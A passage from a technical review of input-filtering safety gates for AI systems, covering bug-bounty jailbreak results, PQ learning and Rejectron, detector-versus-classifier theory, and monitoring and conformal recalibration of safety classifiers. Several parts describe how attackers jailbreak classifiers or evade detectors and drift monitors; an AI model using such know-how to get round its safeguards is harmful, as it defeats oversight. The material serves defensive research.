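The final system uses much less compute than the first. If the first adds about as much as the 2025 version did, the final one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The reduction in refusals is smaller than the comparison with 2025 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design in their own comparison refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic in the background. It includes any genuine attacks among the flagged requests, so the FRR may be slightly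 lower.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The final system had the lowest rate in the table, at 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, compared with 0.019 for the first system. But with only one vulnerability, chance could explain the difference. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the final one would do this well or better about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds of testing.

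A bounty programme may also miss what more skilled attackers can do. Nobody in the programme found an attack that made the two-stage system with no probe answer all the questions in detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

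## Can any method guarantee few false rejections and few successful attacks?

Tests can show that a gate fails, but not that it will withstand the next attack. A proof can cover every attack that meets its assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a system can keep both false rejections and successful attacks low on arbitrary inputs, provided it sees a batch of them before deciding which to reject. Tramèr proved that for gates that judge each input separately, detecting alterations of a given size is as hard as correctly classifying inputs with alterations half that size, if computing time is ignored.

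### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution of the inputs in use, which may include any kind of attack. The system trains a classifier h on n labelled inputs from P. It then receives n unlabelled inputs from Q and chooses which inputs to accept. Two rates describe the result:

- rej(P) is the chance that the system rejects a new input from P.
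- err(Q) is the chance that the system accepts a new input from Q and misclassifies it.

A method achieves PQ learning if, for every P and Q and any ε above zero, it keeps rej(P) + err(Q) at or below ε with high probability, given enough data. As long as legitimate inputs still follow P, rej(P) is the false rejection rate (FRR). err(Q) includes both successful attacks and ordinary mistakes.

No useful method can put a fixed limit on rejections under Q. Suppose a system learns which mushrooms are edible from pictures of 100 species, and all the test pictures show other species. The training data may give no information about them, so a careful system has to reject them all. What can be proved is a limit that depends on how much the distributions differ:

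rej(Q) ≤ rej(P) + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The proof relies on being able to produce an input from Q by drawing one from P and, with probability TV, replacing it. The system can reject the result only if it would have rejected the original or if the original was replaced.

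This limit can be very loose. If the 100 species are equally common in training, and the test pictures show nine of them and one new species in equal numbers, TV is 0.91, but the system only needs to reject the new species, which is 10% of the test pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more useful limit. Rejected inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P make up at most Λ × rej(P) of the test inputs. If some kinds of legitimate request become up to ten times as common, wrong rejections of those requests will therefore be at most ten times the original FRR, as a share of test inputs. This limit does not cover entirely new kinds of legitimate request. The researchers advise against using PQ learning where the training data underrepresent some groups of people, since those people could bear most of the rejections.

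### An example with intervals

Suppose the correct answer is "positive" for numbers between two unknown limits and "negative" for all others. The training data contain negatives at 1, 2 and 9 and positives at 4, 5 and 6, so the lower limit must lie between 2 and 4 and the upper limit between 6 and 9. A system that rejects every number in these two gaps makes no errors on the rest, whatever the attacker submits.

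It also rejects few clean inputs. A new input from P falls in a gap only if adding it to the training data would make it one of the four points bordering the gaps. The chance of this is at most 4/(n + 1), or about 0.4% with 1,000 training inputs.

The problem is harder if all the training inputs are negative, because the positive interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. Rejecting every gap would reject almost everything, but if the system accepts them all, an attacker who knows the interval can repeatedly submit inputs from it. To avoid both outcomes, the system counts the unlabelled test inputs in each gap, rejects any gap with more than k of them, and answers "negative" elsewhere. The whole interval lies in one gap, so the system makes at most k errors.

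With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, the error rate is at most 1%. No more than 99 of the 10,001 gaps can contain over 100 test inputs, so the system rejects about 1% of clean inputs if those gaps are of typical size. If the attacker knows P and concentrates test inputs in the widest gaps, the false rejection rate could reach about 6%.

### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, applies the same idea to other classifiers. It needs a fixed class of candidate classifiers that includes the correct one.

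1. Choose a candidate h that classifies every training input correctly.
2. Look for another candidate c that agrees with h on all training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject all inputs on which h and c differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on the inputs that remain.

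An ordinary training program can carry out step 2 if it finds the candidate with the fewest errors on a given dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training input with h's answer as the label, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite of h's answer. Disagreeing with h on a single training input then adds more errors than disagreeing with h on every accepted test input can remove.

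When the algorithm stops, the error rate is low because the correct classifier is one of the candidates. It agrees with h on the training data, so if h misclassified more than a share ε of the test inputs and the system accepted them, step 2 would find this disagreement and the algorithm would continue.

The FRR is low because Rejectron never rejects a training input. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the rejection rule combines a limited number of candidates. If such a simple rule rejects none of the n training inputs, it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same distribution. The limit on the FRR is proportional to d/(nε), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the permitted error ε doubles the limit. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible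 way. For intervals, d is 2.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Balancing the two errors gives the main result. With probability at least 1 − δ, rej(P) is at most ε* and err(Q) is at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10 and δ = 5%, 100,000 labelled inputs guarantee only an FRR below 10% and an error rate below 20%. Lowering these limits to 1% and 2% takes about 14 million inputs. The formula gives no useful guarantee for a large neural network, because such a network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of adjustable weights.

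When P and Q are the same, the error of ordinary learning falls roughly as d/n, much faster than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes. In one example from their proof, P draws evenly from the numbers 1 to 80,000, and exactly two of the first 400 are positive. The learner sees 10,000 training inputs, and Q draws evenly from the first 400 numbers. With probability at least one half, the training inputs omit at least one of the positives and at least 200 of the first 400 numbers. If the learner then rejects the numbers it has not seen, its FRR is at least 200/80,000, or 0.25%. If it calls them negative, its error rate under Q is at least 1/400, also 0.25%. Calling them positive gives a far higher error rate. More unlabelled inputs do not help, because the learner already knows Q.

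### Conditions behind the guarantee

The proof also covers an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier h and the algorithm, and who can replace any number of test inputs. But the attacker must submit the whole batch before the system decides what to reject. This order matters because the system can detect an attacker who repeats one misclassified input only by examining the test inputs. The method suits systems that can wait for a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter that must answer immediately could run the check daily and flag suspicious images for inspection, but a daily check on a chatbot would run after it had already answered.

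The guarantee limits the share of inputs that cause errors, so it does not rule out individual successful attacks. With an error limit of 1%, up to 100 attacks in a batch of 10,000 inputs could succeed. That may be good enough for a spam filter, but not if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

The correct label of an input must also stay the same between training and use, and one candidate must be right on every input. If the best candidate is wrong on up to a share η of inputs in both training and use, no method can always keep the sum of rej(P) and err(Q) below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that is 3.5%. Rejectron's guarantee is much weaker in this case. Even with unlimited data, it allows an error rate of 30% and an FRR of 57%.

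### The experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified method on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. The two test sets had 48,000 images each, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was upper-case letters. For the rest of the second set, the attacker found one misclassified image of each lower-case letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to a single pixel.

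The method trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected the images that looked most like test images. With a suitable threshold, both the FRR and the error rate were low on both test sets. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to reject without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of 0.81% on the set with upper-case letters but 76.78% on the attack. The 76.78% presumably covers only the copied images, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on the ordinary letters that made up half of the set. SelectiveNet also rejected 21% of ordinary letters.

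The experiment confirms that unlabelled test inputs can expose repeated attacks. It provides little evidence about more careful attackers, because thousands of near-identical copies are easy to recognise as a group. The simplified method also lacks Rejectron's guarantee.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's result concerns attackers who can alter an input by at most a fixed distance ε. A system succeeds on a clean image x, as measured by robust error with detection, if it accepts and correctly classifies x and either rejects or correctly classifies every version of x within distance ε. The following procedure turns such a system into a classifier that never rejects.

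1. Run the system on the image received. If it accepts the image, return its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within distance ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and return the answer for that image.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the system accepts the altered image, its answer is correct, because the image is within ε of x. If the system rejects it, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of it, because x itself is accepted and is that close. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system's answer for that image is also correct. The new classifier therefore resists alterations up to ε/2 on every image where the original system resisted them up to ε.

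Error-correcting codes work similarly, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that resists alterations up to ε/2, one can build a gate that rejects an image if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different answer. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by up to ε and the gate accepts the result. The midpoint between the two images is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is correct at the midpoint because it resists alterations of x up to ε/2. Since the gate accepted the altered image, the classifier gives that image the same, correct answer.

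However, this gate may wrongly reject many clean images. Tramèr cites a classifier that is right on about 79% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel may change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. The converse turns it into a gated system with the same success rate for changes of up to 8 levels. But the gate may reject the clean version of any image on which the original classifier can be fooled, so up to about 21% of clean images could be rejected or misclassified.

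### What published detectors implied

The result gives a quick way to check claims about detectors. If a detector's reported performance implies a classifier far better than any that exists, either its developers have made a breakthrough in classification without noticing or the reported performance is too high. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way. Where the developers reported only separate error rates, the check used

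accuracy under attack ≥ 1 − FRR − miss rate − error rate on clean images.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best one known at the time. The table shows four of these 12, by Miller et al., Raghuram et al., Xu et al. (Feature Squeezing) and Yu et al., and the two exceptions, by Roth et al. and Jha et al.

| Detector | Images | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best known classifier at that distance |
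|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Xu | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu | ImageNet | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet | at least 30% | 55% |

Tramèr describes the 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of them, but Yu's is only two points ahead. The formula may, however, understate what a detector's developers claimed. A detector that passes the check may still be weak, because a claim can be false without implying such a large improvement.

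On handwritten digits, Raghuram's detector reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks at a false rejection rate of at most 20%. But the attacker was allowed to change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit, so a good attack could have replaced one digit with another.

Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke several of the detectors. By contrast, one classifier had a mathematically proven accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 brightness levels, and a gated system had a proven accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8 levels. The gated system thus had nearly the same accuracy for changes twice as large, which closely matches the factor of two that the theory predicts.

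### What the reduction leaves open

The classifier in the proof is too slow to use because step 2 searches a vast number of images. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. If so, even a slow classifier with much higher accuracy would be surprising. This argument comes from experience, not the proof. Detection could still be easier than classification for a computer with limited time.

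The result also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Stickers and patches are usually measured by the area they cover, which does not meet this condition because two patches in different places can change an image in a way that no single patch can. The result is even less informative about jailbreaks, since an attacker may rewrite a request completely, so it does not prove that a good jailbreak detector is impossible.

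The two theorems are compatible. Rejectron can handle arbitrary inputs because it compares them as a group and is allowed a small share of errors, while Tramèr's limit applies to a fixed system that must resist every permitted alteration of an image.

### Making rejection faster

Step 2 of Rejectron can take an impractical amount of computing, because the labels in its artificial dataset often conflict and the program has to find the candidate with the fewest errors. No fast method is known for this, even with some very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces this step with an easier one. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that h classifies as positive from those it classifies as negative. Within each group, it repeatedly trains a classifier to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects whatever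 that classifier flags.

Among the inputs that h calls negative, the correct classifier flags exactly those that h gets wrong, so it would itself be suitable for this job. The training program therefore only has to handle errors in one direction. Kalai and Kanade also prove that any PQ learning method can be turned into such a program, so no easier tool would be enough.

Some classes remain difficult, including conjunctions. A conjunction is a rule that answers "positive" if all of certain conditions hold, such as "contains a link and comes from a new sender". Conjunctions are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but a fast PQ learner for them would also give a fast way to learn rules that join many conjunctions with "or". No one knows whether such a way exists, and the question has been open since 1984.

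In another approach, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the system either certifies that its error on the test set is low or refuses to classify any of it. It must accept the test set if P and Q are the same. There are fast TDS algorithms for halfspaces, which divide inputs with a straight boundary, and *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends them to networks with one hidden layer. These algorithms work for any test inputs, but the training inputs must follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. Under similar conditions, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives fast algorithms that reject individual inputs.

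The basic definition of TDS learning permits rejecting everything after any change in the inputs, so an attacker or a harmless new trend could shut down a deployed service. It makes more sense to treat total rejection as a warning that the classifier needs retraining. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) develops a practical test for changes in the inputs from the ideas behind Rejectron.

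Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that deciding whether to reject a whole test set (TDS learning) is as hard as deciding for each input (PQ learning), up to a reasonable increase in computing time, if the training distribution can be anything. When a TDS learner rejects a test set, it has found a difference between training and test inputs. The proof combines many of these weak signals into a method that divides the inputs into regions and rejects those that contain almost only test inputs. The equivalence means that fast TDS learning of halfspaces without assumptions about the training data would solve the same open problem as fast PQ learning of conjunctions. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle for halfspaces by letting the learner ask, before it sees the test set, for the correct labels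 of inputs it chooses.

### Judging inputs as they arrive

Most gates have to decide on each input before the next one arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of clean inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of others. The paper counts every wrong answer and every rejected clean input as an error, but not the rejection of an attacker's input. After each round, the system learns the correct label but never whether the input came from the attacker.

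Without the option to reject inputs, a classifier may be unable to guarantee few errors even on a simple task. Suppose numbers above an unknown cut-off are positive. An attacker can keep submitting a number between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. Whichever label the classifier gives, some cut-off consistent with the known examples would make it wrong.

Goel and colleagues proved that rejection solves this problem if the system knows the distribution of clean inputs. The total number of errors grows only with d² log T, where T is the number of rounds. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved this to d log T. Its method tracks all the candidates that fit the labels so far. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible label.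 It rejects the input if a lot would remain either way, and otherwise gives the answer that would leave more. Each wrong answer therefore removes a large part of the uncertainty, so the system cannot make many.

For any β above zero, this system makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and on average rejects at most 2T/β clean inputs. The table gives these limits for d = 10 and a million rounds.

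| β | Most mistakes | Most false rejections, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 320 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |

These limits hold even if the attacker adapts to the system's earlier decisions. Of the guarantees in this section, this one comes closest to what an operator would want, but it depends on knowing the exact distribution of clean inputs and on that distribution staying the same.

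A system that doesn't know the clean distribution has to make many more errors of at least one kind. Blanchard and colleagues show that, against an attacker who fixes all the inserted inputs in advance, a method can keep mistakes to the order of T^α and false rejections to the order of dT^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. For some classes, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, raising the limit on mistakes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the limit on false rejections from 10,000 to 1,000.

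The known guarantees are weaker against an attacker who adapts. For linear classifiers with p features, the limits over T rounds include a term of the order of p⁵ (ln T)⁵. With ten features and a million rounds, this term is about 50 billion, much larger than the number of rounds, so the guarantee is meaningless unless the stream is far longer.

Blanchard and colleagues also cover systems that receive the correct label only for inputs they accept. The paper's main example is a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next, where the correct answer is soon available. Many operators get less feedback than this. For example, the operator of a gate in front of a chatbot may never find out that an accepted request was an attack.

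## Can the threshold be corrected while the gate is in use?

An operator can correct a threshold at any time, but must first notice that it is wrong. Measuring the false rejection rate (FRR) or the detection rate requires knowing which inputs were attacks, and operators usually learn this late or never. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier gives no error signal when its accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, so a periodic review may find the problem only after days or weeks.

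The scores themselves are available immediately, and an operator can use them in a repair loop:

1. Compare recent scores with scores from a period when the gate worked well.
2. Raise an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain.
3. Find out what changed, and collect recent clean inputs.
4. Reset the threshold on those inputs.

### Monitoring the scores

One way to compare the scores is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores that are at or below x, and F_w(x) the same share among the latest w scores. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

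D = max |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|, over all x.

If 50% of the reference scores but only 20% of the latest 100 are at or below 0.1, D is at least 0.3. With each new input, the monitor drops the oldest score from the window, adds the new one and recalculates D.

Two samples from the same distribution also differ by chance. With 100 scores in each, D exceeds 0.19 about 5% of the time, and a monitor that recalculates D after every input gives it many chances to exceed any given level. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of these maxima.

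Leong tested the monitor on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models trained to classify prompts, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds, which included paraphrased harmful requests and known jailbreaks. Leong tested each classifier on each kind with 20 random repetitions and with windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 tests.

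The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of the tests, meaning it raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100, the alarm came after an average of 39.7 new inputs. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 tests, so every failure was an alarm before the change or on the unchanged stream. The table gives the average delay in inputs for four of the five changes, over both window sizes, and the share of unchanged streams with a false alarm.

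| Classifier | Paraphrased requests | Requests in Singlish | Known jailbreaks | Requests with odd strings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The false alarm rates are for streams of 500 prompts. A service with a million inputs a day receives 2,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. A large service would need longer windows and a much higher alarm level relative to chance variation.

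In these tests, all inputs changed at once. If only a share m of the inputs changes, D cannot exceed m, apart from chance variation. In one experiment with DeBERTa, the alarm level was 0.292 and new prompts gradually rose to 30% of the stream. The monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. Using 500 reference scores instead of 100, an easy improvement, lowered the alarm level to 0.187, and the monitor then detected the change in all 10.

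Methods that add up small deviations over time can detect smaller changes. In a simulation by Leong, one such method, CUSUM, took about 930 inputs to detect a stream in which 4% of prompts were new. But on varied harmless traffic, its false alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

### What an alarm means

An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the gate may be just as accurate as before. In Leong's tests, the prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have scored them differently and set off the alarm. The fifth kind of change hid harmful passages in long texts, but the software truncated most of the texts before the harmful passage. The monitor still raised an alarm because the harmless text that remained also scored differently from the reference prompts.

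The gate can also become less accurate without triggering an alarm. The attacks that detectors missed in Biswas's study scored like clean inputs, so they would barely affect D. False rejections can rise unnoticed too, because the FRR depends on the few highest scores. If 3% of clean inputs move from low scores to just above the threshold, the FRR rises from 1% to 4%, but D is only about 0.03. A count of rejections would reveal the rise much sooner, since the gate would reject about 40 of every 1,000 clean inputs instead of 10.

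Ordinary variety among users also causes false alarms. Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including programming, creative writing and longer conversations, and ran the monitor on DeBERTa's scores. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level using the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Some of these false alarms may have reflected a real problem. Creative writing was their main cause, and DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts above 0.5, its threshold for unsafe text. Leong removed those prompts before measuring the false alarm rate. An operator who adjusts the monitor to such traffic should therefore also check how much of it the gate rejects.

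### Harmless shift or attack?

After an alarm, the operator has to find out whether users have changed or an attack has begun. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of recent images with a reference set of clean ones. Their method combines two measures of the image classifier's internal features. The first compares how spread out the features are in the two sets. If V is one minus the average similarity between two images in a set, the measure is

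(V_reference − V_batch)².

The second adds random noise to each image many times and compares how the features fluctuate. Attacked images often lie close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes have larger effects.

A permutation test determines how large a difference chance could produce. It pools the reference images and the batch, divides them at random into sets of the original sizes, and recalculates the difference. After many repetitions, the test flags the batch if the original difference is among the largest 5%. If the reference images and the batch come from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

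Like Leong's monitor, this test can react to harmless changes. Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10. Each test compared a batch of 50 images with 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. The spread measure flagged 9.75% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, and the noise measure flagged 7.77%. Both flagged every batch of attacked images.

The differences were much larger for attacked images than for the newer photographs, so a higher threshold could separate the two. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold so that the test flagged only a fixed share of CIFAR-10.1 batches.

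| False alarms allowed on CIFAR-10.1 | Detection, spread measure | Detection, noise measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.93% | 99.57% |
| 3% | 100.00% | 99.90% |

An operator can apply the same idea by including data from known harmless changes, such as a product launch or a new group of users, when setting the alarm level. The test then tolerates differences of that size. The CIFAR-10.1 result covers only one mild shift, though, and a larger harmless change could still look like an attack.

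Every image in the attacked batches was an attack, which is rare in practice. The next table shows how often the combined method flagged batches with fewer attacks, at a permitted false alarm rate of 5%.

| Share of attacks | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

With 2% attacks, the test is barely better than chance. The difference between the reference set and the new batch shrinks in proportion to the share of attacks, and halving that share requires about four times as much data. Larger batches help only up to a point because the reference set is also a sample. With n reference images and m new ones, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), which is always less than n. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 images raises the effective sample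 size only from 33 to 91.

An attacker who knows the test can also make it less reliable. In one such experiment, the combined method flagged only 44.8% of batches that consisted entirely of attacks. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a batch is clean, and the operator still has to inspect individual inputs before using them to reset the threshold.

### Collecting clean inputs

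The alarm usually comes long before enough new inputs have arrived to reset the threshold. Forty inputs may be enough to detect a change, but showing that the false rejection rate is below 1% takes at least 299 clean ones.

The sample used to reset the threshold has to include rejected inputs. All accepted inputs score at or below the current threshold, so a quantile of their scores can only keep the threshold where it is or lower it, even if it is already too low. Repeating this would make the gate stricter each time.

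The operator only has to label the highest-scoring inputs, because the highest clean scores determine the threshold. Suppose the operator has 10,000 recent inputs and wants to be 95% confident that the FRR is below 1%. As calculated earlier, the gate may then reject about 83 of the clean inputs. The operator can label inputs from the highest score downwards until 84 are clean, and set the threshold at the score of the 84th clean input. If the sample contains 100 attacks, this takes at most 184 labels. The few attacks left among the unlabelled inputs hardly change the result.

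### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is another way to set the threshold. It assumes that the held-out inputs and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true of independent inputs from a single distribution, but not if the distribution changes after the held-out inputs are collected.

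Suppose the operator has n clean scores and a new clean input arrives. If there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th lowest held-out score is therefore k/(n + 1). To keep the FRR at or below α, the operator chooses

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. With 1,000 clean inputs and α = 1%, k is 991, and the chance of rejecting the next clean input is 10/1,001, or just below 1%.

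This guarantee holds on average over the held-out samples the operator might have drawn. With a sample of 1,000, the true FRR lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. The Neyman–Pearson method described earlier uses k = 996 to limit the FRR of the chosen threshold with 95% confidence.

Conformal prediction can also produce sets of possible answers. Each candidate answer gets a score for how badly it fits the input, and the set includes all answers that score at or below the threshold. The share of sets that contain the correct answer is called the coverage, and the guarantee is that coverage is at least 1 − α on average. A safety classifier could return "harmless", "harmful", both or neither, and pass the last two cases to a human.

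### Weighting old inputs to match new traffic

If the traffic changes, the operator can sometimes reuse the old labelled inputs by giving more weight to those that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves that this restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each answer for a given input does not.

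The weight of an input x is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q describe how common such inputs were before and after the change. For a new input x, each old input x_i counts as the share

w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

The remaining share goes to the new input, whose score the calculation conservatively treats as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α.

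Take 1,000 clean inputs, of which 100 are about computer security. If security questions grow from 10% to 50% of legitimate traffic, each old security question gets a weight of 5 and every other input a weight of 0.56. The threshold now depends heavily on 100 inputs and is less precise. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which here gives 360 instead of 1,000.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the correct weights raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

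In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). Coverage was 91.0% with these estimates. Like the method by Goldwasser and colleagues, this needs inputs from the new traffic but not their labels.

A gate's unlabelled traffic, however, may contain attacks. Old clean inputs that resemble those attacks then get too much weight. These inputs tend to have high scores, so the threshold rises.

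*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses similar weights for label shift, where the proportions of the answers change. A gate with a threshold based only on clean inputs does not need that correction, because its FRR does not depend on how common attacks are. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) develops weighted thresholds with a guarantee that holds for the particular sample used to set them. Very large weights are a problem here too. In one example, a small group of inputs has a weight of 21, and under a simple bound the sample counts as if it were 21 times smaller.

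### When the weights collapse

The aircraft data have only five features per measurement, but a language model represents a prompt with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Leong tried the weighting method on the four safety classifiers, using 300 labelled prompts and a coverage target of 90%. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10 to prevent extreme values.

| Classifier | Coverage before the change | Jailbreaks, no weights | Jailbreaks, with weights | Paraphrases, no weights | Paraphrases, with weights |
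|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Weighting helped DeBERTa but did little for the other three. For those, the program that estimated the weights could distinguish old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so all 300 got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weighting, but they also give the highest possible effective sample size, 300, so that measure didn't reveal the problem.

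Some of the small gains were side effects of the formula. Leong gave the new input a fixed weight of 1, ten times the weight of each old prompt. This weighting alone moved the threshold from the 90.3rd to the 93rd percentile of the old scores.

Compressing the model's representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights largely solved the problem for jailbreaks. It raised coverage by 33 points for Llama Guard, to 88.5%, and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, to 89.5%. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong did not measure whether compression also restores coverage for other changes.

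Another experiment shows that such a perfect separation can mean little. Leong randomly divided prompts from the same source into two groups and trained a program to tell them apart using Text-Moderation's 768 numbers per prompt. The program correctly classified 94% of its training prompts, but because it had memorised them, its AUROC on other prompts was 0.53, close to guessing. Operators can detect this by testing the program on unseen prompts before relying on its weights.

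The coverage figures are also hard to translate into error rates. All the old prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the change from old to new prompts violated the assumption behind the guarantee. A classifier can increase its coverage by answering "harmless or harmful" more often, and Leong did not measure how often this happened. DeBERTa's 98.5% could therefore mean that it left many more decisions to humans.

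### Adjusting the threshold after every input

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating how the traffic has changed. Their method adjusts the threshold whenever it learns whether the last decision was wrong. For a gate, let α be the target FRR and α_t the rate the operator currently uses to choose the threshold from past clean scores. After each clean input, the rule is

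α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the gate rejected the input and 0 otherwise. A false rejection lowers α_t and so raises the threshold. A correct acceptance lowers the threshold slightly. The step size γ determines how fast this happens.

After T clean inputs, the share of false rejections differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT),

however the inputs change. With a starting value and target of 1% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the limit is about 199/T. Guaranteeing an FRR within one percentage point of the target therefore takes about 19,900 clean inputs.

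A test of the method used share-price volatility, where the correct answer is available the next day. For four shares on which a fixed threshold clearly failed, the method kept coverage within the range that chance would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives guarantees for shorter periods and adapts to changes in how fast the data shift.

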